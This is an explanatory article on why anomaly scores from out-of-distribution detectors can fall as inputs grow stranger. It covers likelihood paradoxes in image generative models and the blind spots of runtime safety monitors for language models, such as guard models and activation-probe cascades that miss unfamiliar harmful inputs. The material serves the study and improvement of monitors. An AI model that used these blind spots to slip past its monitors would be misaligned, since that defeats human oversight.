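# When anomaly scores fall as inputs become stranger in AI runtime monitors

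## What is an anomaly score, and how can it fall as inputs get stranger?

An anomaly score is a number that a program called a detector gives to an input, such as a photograph, a prompt or a whole conversation. A higher score should mean that the input is less like the data used to fit the detector. Engineers use these scores to catch inputs that are unlike a machine-learning system's training data and that the system may handle badly, such as a new kind of object on a sorting belt, an image from a failing camera or a request phrased in an unexpected way. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source than the training data.

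With many detectors, the anomaly score rises at first as inputs get stranger, then falls. A slightly unusual photograph scores high, while a blank image, or a page with one word repeated, scores as ordinary or even as more ordinary than the training data. Such a score is called non-monotone, and an automatic safety check that relies on it can let the strangest inputs through without an alarm.

### From ordinary data to an alarm

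In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that this definition leaves a good deal open, including how to measure distance and where to set the cut-off. The choice of measure matters because two images can be close together pixel by pixel yet far apart in a neural network's internal representation.

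Engineers usually build the detector and set its threshold using only ordinary data. They fit the detector to ordinary inputs, which may mean estimating a probability distribution or just an average and a spread. Then they score other ordinary inputs that weren't used in the fitting, and pick a threshold that few of them exceed. The detector then flags any input that scores above the threshold. This method is attractive because engineers don't have to collect examples of anomalies in advance.

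Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, apply this procedure to conversations with a language model. They choose the threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = α, where S(x) is the score of a safe, ordinary conversation x and α is the share of these conversations they allow to be falsely flagged, set at 0.01. Their ordinary test set holds 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 of them score above the threshold.

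Those 22 are false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all ordinary inputs, here 1%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of inputs deserving a flag that get one. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. At a 1% false positive rate, one safety classifier that Feng and colleagues trained caught 90.8% of new unsafe conversations resembling its training data. On seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that data, its recall ranged from 0% to 82.7%.

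A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. More usefully, it equals the probability that the score ranks an OOD input above an ordinary one, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Random scores give 0.5, as Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

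Suppose ten ordinary inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A threshold of 9.5 flags one of them, a false positive rate of 10%. Four damaged photographs score 7.5, 9.8, 12 and 15. Three exceed the threshold, so recall is 75%. Pairing each damaged photograph with each ordinary input makes 40 pairs. The damaged photograph scores higher in 7 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 36 of them, so the AUROC is 36/40 = 0.9.

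If the same detector scores four blank images at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, it flags none of them. A blank image outscores an ordinary one in 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.15. The score separates blank images from ordinary ones rather well, but it ranks the blank ones as less anomalous. Pooling all eight strange inputs gives an AUROC of 42/80, or 0.525, which looks like guessing and hides both the high AUROC on the other four and the reversed ranking of the blank images.

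### Where the number comes from

One family of scores uses a generative model, which is a model trained to imitate its data. The model assigns every input a likelihood, which is a probability or, for continuous values, a probability density. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so improbable inputs score high. For images, researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the input. A colour image 32 pixels square has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so 3 bits per dimension amounts to 9,216 bits for the whole image.

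For text the usual form is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data.

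Paplhám and colleagues restate a classical result that the best possible score for separating two sources is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of the strange source divided by that of the ordinary one. A detector fitted only on ordinary data estimates only the denominator. It will do badly if the strange inputs gather where the model also puts high density, and Salehi and colleagues warn that some likelihood models rate unseen abnormal data above normal data. The standard example is an image model trained on the animals and vehicles of the CIFAR-10 dataset that assigns higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images.

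Another family of detectors uses the lists of numbers, called activations or features, that a neural network computes as it processes an input. The detector records the features of ordinary inputs and scores a new input by how far its features are from them, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training features.

A classifier's output can also serve as an anomaly score. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest probability that an image classifier gives to any label, reasoning that low confidence signals an unfamiliar image. For language models, the important case is the guard model, a classifier trained to label prompts or conversations as safe or unsafe. Its output estimates harm rather than unfamiliarity, and a chat in a language absent from the training data can be strange but harmless. But a developer who relies on a guard model needs its score to stay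 high for harmful conversations unlike any in its training set, so it matters whether the score falls as harmful inputs become stranger.

All of these can work as runtime monitors, meaning automatic checks that score a model's inputs, outputs or activations while people use it. Feng and colleagues use a guard model to score the user's messages and the assistant's replies. A second language model, tuned only on safe conversations, computes the perplexity of the same text. The distance score uses activations from the guard model's last hidden layer. Feng and colleagues add a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score and apply one threshold to the sum. If the sum crosses the threshold, the system can block the reply or send the conversation to the developer for review.

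A monitor can also read the deployed model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that use these activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the deployed model produces the activations anyway, and Google now runs such probes on its Gemini models. The paper also tests a cascade with two thresholds. Requests with probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those with scores above the upper one are flagged, and a slower language-model classifier handles the rest. This saves a great deal of computation, but a harmful request whose probe score drops below the lower threshold never reaches the more capable classifier.

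### Rising, saturating and falling scores

The invented numbers below show three ways a score can behave as inputs get stranger. The detector flags anything above 5.

| Shape | Ordinary | Mildly odd | Very odd | Extreme | Strange inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 6 | 9 | 14 | none |
| Saturating | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Falling | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | very odd, extreme |

A saturating score stops rising once inputs are strange enough. Here the plateau doesn't harm detection, but a reviewer couldn't use the score to decide which alarm to look at first. If the score had levelled off at 4, the monitor would have caught nothing.

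With the falling score, the two strangest inputs both go unflagged. The extreme input scores below the ordinary one, so an AUROC computed on many such inputs would drop below 0.5, and a two-sided threshold, which also flags unusually low scores, might catch it. The very odd input scores 4, still above the ordinary input's 2, so the AUROC for inputs like it could be high even though the threshold misses them. Anyone who tested the detector only on mildly odd inputs would not discover these misses.

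Tests of real detectors show similar patterns. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of food items from an industrial sorting machine. They then tested 22 detectors on three grades of OOD input: other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones, and unrelated public photographs. For GRAM, a detector that uses activations from many layers, the average AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.94 to nearly 1. For the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs, it rose from 0.78 to 0.85, then fell to 0.69. RankFeat scored 0.50, 0.54 and 0.36, so it tended to rank the unrelated photographs as *more* ordinary than the familiar foods. These are averages over whole datasets that differ in more than strangeness, and they do not track any single input as it gets stranger.

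*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports something close to saturation. Several detectors built on CIFAR-10 separated OOD images from ordinary ones well, but the scores for different kinds of OOD image overlapped so heavily that the kinds were hard to tell apart by score.

### Who decides what is stranger?

The table works only because its columns are in a known order. With real data, someone has to supply that order without using the detector being tested.

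Near-OOD inputs differ slightly from the training data and far-OOD inputs differ greatly. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines them by distance from the training set and adds that far-OOD samples "are very easy to detect". That claim may be true or false if "far" refers to distance, but it is true by definition if "far" means "easy to detect". The second meaning also leaves no way to describe a score that falls as inputs get farther from the training data. Some benchmarks nevertheless sort inputs by how easy they are to detect. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the near and far groups commonly used with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, follow detection difficulty rather than strict similarity of content. Under that rule, a blank image that every detector missed would count as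 near-OOD.

So strangeness has to be measured separately from the anomaly score. Labels such as "extreme" also depend on the training data. Krumpl and colleagues count ImageNet photographs as extreme for a food classifier, while *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats ImageNet as the ordinary data and handwritten digits as extreme.

The simplest measure of strangeness is dose, meaning how much controlled damage has been done to an ordinary input. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich used it for ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity each. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) applies it to medical tables by multiplying a feature by larger and larger factors. Dose can only rank inputs that were damaged in the same way. For example, *SwordBench*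 (2026) reports that for one widely used image model, Gaussian noise visibly hurts accuracy from level 3, while shot noise, a closely related corruption, does so from level 4.

Researchers can measure how different two datasets are by testing how easily a separate classifier tells them apart. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) pass images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, then train a linear classifier on its features to predict whether an image comes from the training set or the test set. Their measure is the average probability the classifier assigns to the right answer for test images, which is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They note that a test set made only of the red cars from the training data, for example, would get a high value although nothing in it is new.

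A related approach measures distances in the features of an outside model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) combines four such distances because one of them ordered the datasets differently depending on the version of the outside model.

The remaining choice is human judgement, which can be as informal as deciding that glass is further from almonds than walnuts are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) quantify it by measuring how much less accurately people recognise objects when images are distorted. They use this drop to sort 65 combinations of distortion and level into near, far and extreme groups, plus a reference group that people recognise about as accurately as clean images.

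These measures can conflict. In 7 of those 65 conditions, the dose was above zero but human accuracy did not change significantly. Removing all of an image's contrast, the maximum dose, leaves a plain grey rectangle. People can no longer name the object, yet few would find a grey rectangle puzzling. The measures also reach their limits at different points. Once a classifier separates two datasets perfectly, or people are reduced to guessing, neither measure can show which of two inputs is stranger, and falling scores do the most harm in that range. Dose can still increase there, but it tracks only the one kind of damage the experimenter chose.

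## Which experiments showed models preferring unfamiliar images?

The best-documented cases of anomaly scores falling as inputs become stranger come from generative models of images. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training a model to estimate the probability density of ordinary inputs and treating any input with a low density as novel. Researchers long thought this was out of reach for photographs because their density models were too crude. By 2018 neural networks were good enough to try it, and in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that the models often assigned higher densities to unfamiliar images than to ordinary ones.

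Most of their tests use Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. Glow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts those steps so that the numbers in z look like independent draws from a bell curve. The likelihood of an image then has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first part is the density of z under the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. Glow computes both exactly, while some other generative models give only a lower bound on the likelihood.

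Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then tested each model on images of the same size from a dataset it was not trained on, using SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST handwritten digits for the FashionMNIST model. The table gives the average anomaly scores in bits per dimension.

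| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One constant shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Unfamiliar dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| The model's own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models scored the unfamiliar dataset as more ordinary than the images they had trained on. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. A few outliers could have distorted the averages, so the researchers also plotted the full distributions, which showed that the house numbers as a group had shifted towards high likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN itself gave SVHN 2.057 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 model came within a third of a bit per dimension of that without training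 on any house numbers.

In the first and last rows, a plain grey square and a field of random coloured dots are both about as far from a photograph of a truck as a small image can be, but the grey square got the lowest score in its column and the random dots got the highest. An uncompressed pixel value takes 8 bits, so the model's score of 15.8 bits on the random dots was far worse than if it had treated every value as equally likely.

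Other pairs of datasets showed the same effect. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to the portraits. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet by a wide margin, and to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 by a modest one. But the effect runs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihood to clothing than to digits. Tests on only those two pairs would have suggested that likelihood works well as an anomaly score.

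### Attempts to make the reversal go away

Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result with an earlier flow called RealNVP and with two quite different kinds of model, which suggests that Glow itself was not the cause. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. PixelCNN and the VAE both gave higher likelihood to MNIST than to the training data when trained on FashionMNIST, and to SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10.

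Glow's likelihood has two parts, the density of z and a volume term. In the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the density of z was slightly lower for house numbers (SVHN) than for CIFAR-10 images, as it should be, but the volume term was higher for house numbers by enough to reverse the total. To test whether the volume term caused the problem, the researchers changed Glow's layers. An ordinary layer leaves half of its input values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The scale makes the volume term differ from image to image, so they removed it and kept only the shift. The volume term was then the same for every image and couldn't affect the ranking. When they retrained this constant-volume Glow on CIFAR-10, it still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the training images, so the volume term can't be the whole cause.

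Stopping the training early didn't help either, because the score for SVHN stayed below the score for CIFAR-10 throughout training. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, however, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) found that partly trained models can do well with a different score, which measures how much an input would change the model's parameters in one training step. They first reproduced the reversal with Glow for both CIFAR-10 and CelebA against SVHN. With the new score, partly trained models mostly did as well as fully trained ones or better. They also report that partial training reduces the overlap between datasets when likelihood is the score. Less overlap makes two datasets easier to tell apart, but it doesn't put them in the right order.

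Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glows from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, with almost identical results.

In another experiment, they moved all the pixel values of ordinary images towards mid-grey, which reduces the contrast. The likelihood of both the CIFAR-10 images and the house numbers went up, so their anomaly scores fell. The subject of each picture stayed the same and only the damage grew, so the fall can't be due to some peculiarity of house numbers.

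Several groups noticed the problem at about the same time. Nalisnick and colleagues credit Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang with independently finding the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal in Glow. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich had found that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, was an unreliable outlier detector, as had Alireza Shafaei, Mark Schmidt and James Little. Earlier work on generative models had noted that constant inputs often get the highest likelihood.

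### Twelve datasets in a row

Comparing two datasets at a time can show that the order reverses, but it gives little information about when. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared twelve datasets, all resized to 32 pixels square. They trained a Glow and a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed an AUROC for each dataset against the CIFAR-10 training images. The table lists the datasets from highest to lowest average likelihood under PixelCNN++. The last column uses no generative model. Its anomaly score is the size of the image after PNG compression, which is lossless, so a more intricate image makes a larger file.

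| Images | Glow | PixelCNN++ | PNG size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.506 | not given |
| CIFAR-100 (animals, objects) | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
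| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.356 or 0.357 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For a model trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST has an AUROC of 0.001 and CIFAR-100 has one of 0.582, close to the 0.564 for CIFAR-10's own test images. Few people would call CIFAR-100 the stranger of the two datasets, because, like CIFAR-10, it consists of small colour photographs, and some of its classes overlap with CIFAR-10's. Noise, which resembles neither dataset, has a perfect AUROC of 1.000.

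An AUROC this low limits the share of unfamiliar images that any alarm threshold can flag at a given false positive rate. Recall never drops as the threshold loosens, so the area under the curve is at least recall × (1 − false positive rate). If a threshold on Glow's score flags 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, it can flag at most 0.083 / 0.99, or 8.4%, of the house numbers. For MNIST the limit is about 0.1%.

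The top five rows are plain images, many with large empty backgrounds, and the bottom row has no regularity. This suggested to Serrà and colleagues that likelihood depends mainly on an image's complexity. To test this, they divided images of random pixels into square blocks, replaced each block with its average colour, and scored the results with the CIFAR-10 Glow. They used blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. A width of 1 leaves the noise unchanged, and a width of 32 turns the whole image a single colour. The likelihood rose with each increase in block width.

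None of these images looks like a CIFAR-10 photograph. The score starts far above that of ordinary photographs and, judging by the results for constant colours, ends far below it. Some blocky patterns in between must score about the same as photographs, so no threshold on this score would separate them from photographs.

However, the experiment reduces contrast as well as detail, because averaging many random values pulls the result towards mid-grey. A block 32 pixels wide averages 1,024 values in each colour channel, which shrinks the typical spread from about 74 grey levels to about 2. The greying experiment had already shown that lower contrast alone raises likelihood. Both changes make an image easier to compress, so the result fits the complexity account but does not distinguish it from an account based on contrast.

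Serrà and colleagues then compared likelihood with compressed size image by image. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compression format, of which they tested three. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78. They concluded that compressed size would perform about the same as likelihood at detecting OOD images.

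PNG size alone comes close to reproducing the models' scores at the two ends of the table, but less so in the middle. It gives traffic signs an AUROC of about 0.36, which makes them look more ordinary than CIFAR-10, while Glow gives them 0.609. For faces in CelebA, the AUROC is 0.414 with PNG size and 0.621 with Glow. The models have evidently learned something about photographs beyond how well they compress. A correlation over all twelve datasets understates this difference because the extreme values for blank images and pure noise dominate the result.

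The score in these models mostly follows image complexity, and an image can differ from the training data by being either simpler or more complex. Far-OOD images therefore get both the lowest and the highest scores, while some photographs of unfamiliar things score in the middle, with the ordinary ones. This means the score does not always fall as images get stranger.

### Newer flows and diffusion models

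These experiments are old by the standards of the field, and image generators have improved enormously since. The reversal has survived the change. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, retrained Glow along with ResFlow, a flow with a different architecture. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used flow matching, a newer method in which a network learns to move random noise smoothly along a path until it becomes an image. Running the path in reverse gives a likelihood. The AUROCs of plain likelihood are close to the old ones:

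| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.992 |
| ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.997 |
| Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.980 |

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show the same effect. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10, and it gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. These tests all use the same few collections of tiny images, so they don't show how the newer models score larger photographs.

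One of the two original examples, FashionMNIST against MNIST, didn't replicate in Kim and Yoon's experiments. Models trained on FashionMNIST ranked MNIST as stranger, with an AUROC of 0.88 for ResFlow and 0.74 for Glow. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images to 32 pixels square and copied the grey channel three times to imitate colour, which may account for the difference. Preprocessing can change results greatly. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs an image, and the detector had apparently been detecting the blur.

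In a newer, better-controlled test of what changes the score, Kim and Yoon added faint random noise to the house numbers and scored them with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is under three grey levels out of 256, far too little to hide a digit. The clean house numbers had scored as more ordinary than the training data, but the noisy ones almost always scored as more anomalous.

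Bomatter and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 images damaged with 19 kinds of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Their flow-matching model had an AUROC of 1.00 for each of the four kinds that add random speckle. For reduced contrast it was 0.19, for Gaussian blur and zoom blur 0.20, for defocus and motion blur 0.26, and for fog 0.33. The score rose when the damage added fine detail and fell when it smoothed detail away. Differences in subject can't explain this, because the underlying photographs were the same throughout. The average over all 19 kinds was 0.59, which again hides the reversed rankings. The researchers pooled the five severity levels, so we can't tell from these figures whether the score keeps falling as blur gets worse.

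The researchers also found the link between likelihood and complexity within CIFAR-10, without blank images or noise to exaggerate it. The photographs with the highest likelihood were simple and had plain backgrounds. When the researchers mixed the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, the images with the highest and lowest likelihood both came from CIFAR-10.

Ensembles have worked no better with the new models. Choi and Jang proposed training several models and lowering an image's rating when they disagree about it, expecting them to disagree most about unfamiliar images. According to figures that Serrà and colleagues compiled, this gave an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but Bomatter and colleagues got only 0.332 with five flow-matching models. Those models disagreed about SVHN's house numbers no more consistently than about CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because flow matching gives much the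 same likelihoods each time a model is trained.

Replacing the pixels did change the order. When Ding and colleagues passed the images through a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a diffusion model to the classifier's internal features, CIFAR-10 got higher likelihood than SVHN. The benefit depends on which network supplies the features. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as the strange data, features from a network called DINOv2 gave an AUROC of 0.993. Features from another network, MAE, gave 0.414, which means the ranking was reversed again. Two detectors that use distances instead of likelihoods also dropped below 0.5 on the MAE features, which suggests that the features, rather than the likelihood, caused that failure.

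## Why does a model give high probability to simple inputs it has never seen?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images, although it never seems to produce a house number when it generates pictures. The high likelihood is surprising because training raises the likelihood of the training images, and a density must add up to 1 over all possible images, which should leave less for everything else. A good explanation has to cover both the high likelihood and the apparent absence of house numbers from the generated pictures. It also has to cover why the effect appears when the unfamiliar images are plainer than the training images but not when they are more complex.

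### Plain images cost fewer bits

A likelihood can be read as a file size. An ideal compression program based on a model p would store an image x in −log₂ p(x) bits. If the images come from a source q, their average cost is

E_q[−log₂ p(x)] = E_q[−log₂ q(x)] + E_q[log₂ (q(x)/p(x))] = H(q) + D(q‖p)

The middle step adds and subtracts log₂ q(x). H(q) is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits needed with the best possible code for q. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits the program uses because its code suits p instead. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if p and q are the same.

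*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain the reversal. The anomaly score includes both the divergence, which measures how badly the model fits the incoming images, and the entropy of those images. Suppose a source emits the letter A half the time and seven other letters equally often. A perfect model of this source needs 2.4 bits per letter on average. If the model is then given a different source that emits only A, it needs 1 bit per letter, which is zero entropy plus 1 bit of divergence. The new source therefore gets a lower anomaly score than the one the model fits perfectly.

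The scores that Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow allow a rough version of this split, in bits per dimension:

| | SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model | MNIST under the FashionMNIST model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost under a model of their own | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Excess under this model | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Total score | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| The model's own test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |

An excess of 0.332 bits per value over 3,072 values comes to about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model needs these extra bits because it is unfamiliar with house numbers. But house numbers needed about 4,300 fewer bits per image than CIFAR-10 photographs to begin with, so they still need fewer bits even with the excess.

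The top row only approximates the entropy. The Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't fit SVHN perfectly, so its 2.057 bits include some divergence. The true entropy of SVHN is probably lower, and its divergence from the CIFAR-10 model higher by the same amount. The 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 also include an unknown amount of divergence.

The identity explains the direction of the effect. When a model trained on house numbers scores CIFAR-10 photographs, the photographs have both higher entropy and higher divergence than the house numbers, so both terms raise their score. The identity also explains the extreme cases. A single grey image has no entropy, so its whole score of 0.589 is divergence. Uniformly random pixel values have 8 bits of entropy each, so about 7.8 bits of their score of 15.8 are divergence.

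These are averages, but a monitor scores one input at a time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem extend the result to individual inputs with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. For a random house number and a random CIFAR-10 image, let μ be the average amount by which the house number's log-likelihood exceeds the image's, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. The house number then has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². If σ is half of μ, at least 75% of pairs are ranked in the wrong order, and if σ is a third of μ, the minimum rises to about 89%.

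In Kim and Yoon's noise experiment, a noise level of about 0.01 was enough to make house numbers score as strange, which allows a more exact check. An image source with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ grey levels has ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits per value. That equals 3.464, the score of the CIFAR-10 test images, when σ is 2.67 grey levels, or 0.0104 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that noise level, no model could give the noisy house numbers an average score below 3.464. The match is partly luck, because the two groups trained different Glows, but entropy alone gives roughly the noise level at which the house numbers start to score as strange.

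Still, the identity is true by arithmetic for any model, good or bad, and it doesn't explain why the divergence is so small. If real CIFAR-10 data contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the finite scores suggest an imperfect fit.

### Low contrast keeps an image near the peak

Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed an explanation based on the average and spread of pixel values. They approximated the log-likelihood around a point x₀ by its slope and curvature. For training data p* and unfamiliar data q, the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

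E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ (mean_q − mean_p*) + ½ Tr[∇²log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

The slope ∇log p multiplies the difference between the two average images. The curvature ∇²log p multiplies the difference in spread, where Σ is a matrix of variances and covariances around x₀. Near the top of a bell curve, the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction, so data with less spread lies closer to the peak and has a higher likelihood on average.

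To get a usable result, Nalisnick and colleagues assumed that the two datasets have the same average image, which removes the location term. The assumption is loose but not absurd, since the averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by less than 38 grey levels out of 256 at every position. They also ignored covariances between different pixels and used the constant-volume version of Glow, in which only the density of z can affect the ranking. The predicted advantage of house numbers is then

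(1 / 2σ_z²) × (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in the three colour channels, summed over all pixel positions. The factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights, and σ_z² is the variance of the bell curve for z. Squares can't be negative, so the model gives SVHN's house numbers higher probability whatever the weights are. This fits the finding that neither stopping training early nor averaging five models removed the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average and a smaller spread.

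The formula predicts that halving an image's contrast around the average, which leaves a quarter of the variance, should raise its likelihood, and that further reductions should keep raising it until only the average image is left. This agrees with the greying experiment and with the very low anomaly score of a plain grey square. The formula also correctly ranks several datasets by likelihood. Of the colour collections, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN the highest likelihood.

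The formula does much worse on the size of the effect. Uniform random noise has about 1.35 times the total variance of CIFAR-10. When scaled to match the measured gap of 1.075 bits for SVHN, with equal weight on each colour channel, the formula puts noise about 2 bits per dimension above CIFAR-10. The measured difference is 12.3 bits. The comparison is rough because the measured scores for noise and CIFAR-10 come from the ordinary Glow rather than the constant-volume one. But the formula leaves out the correlations between neighbouring pixels that distinguish a photograph from noise.

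### High density with almost no probability

A model can assign high density to images of house numbers and never generate one, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple images occupy regions so thin that they have almost no probability, even when their density is very high.

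Local intrinsic dimension measures how thin a set of similar images is by counting the independent directions in which an image can change and still belong to the set. A point on a circle drawn on paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the paper has two dimensions. A square of one colour can vary in only three ways, its amounts of red, green and blue, while a photograph of a truck can vary in far more.

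Their example uses a model in three dimensions with two bell-shaped clouds far apart. The cloud of ordinary data is a flat disc, with a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The other cloud is a needle, with a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. It holds a small fraction δ of the probability. The density at the centre of a cloud is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its three spreads, so

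density in needle / density in disc = [δ / (σε²)] / [(1 − δ) / (σ²ε)] = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the centre of the needle has ten times the density of the centre of the disc, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

The contrast can be far more extreme for images, which have thousands of dimensions. If images of house numbers have an entropy of H bits, they are spread over roughly 2^H possibilities. If the CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of about 2^−(H + D), then all of them together have a probability of about 2^−D. With D estimated at 1,020 bits, the model would generate a house number about once in 10^307 images, yet it would give a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. These are rough estimates, but they show that a model can give high density to individual images of a kind it would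 almost never generate.

The geometry also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images filled more dimensions than the ordinary ones, a high density over such a large volume would add up to a large probability. The model would then often generate those images, which doesn't happen.

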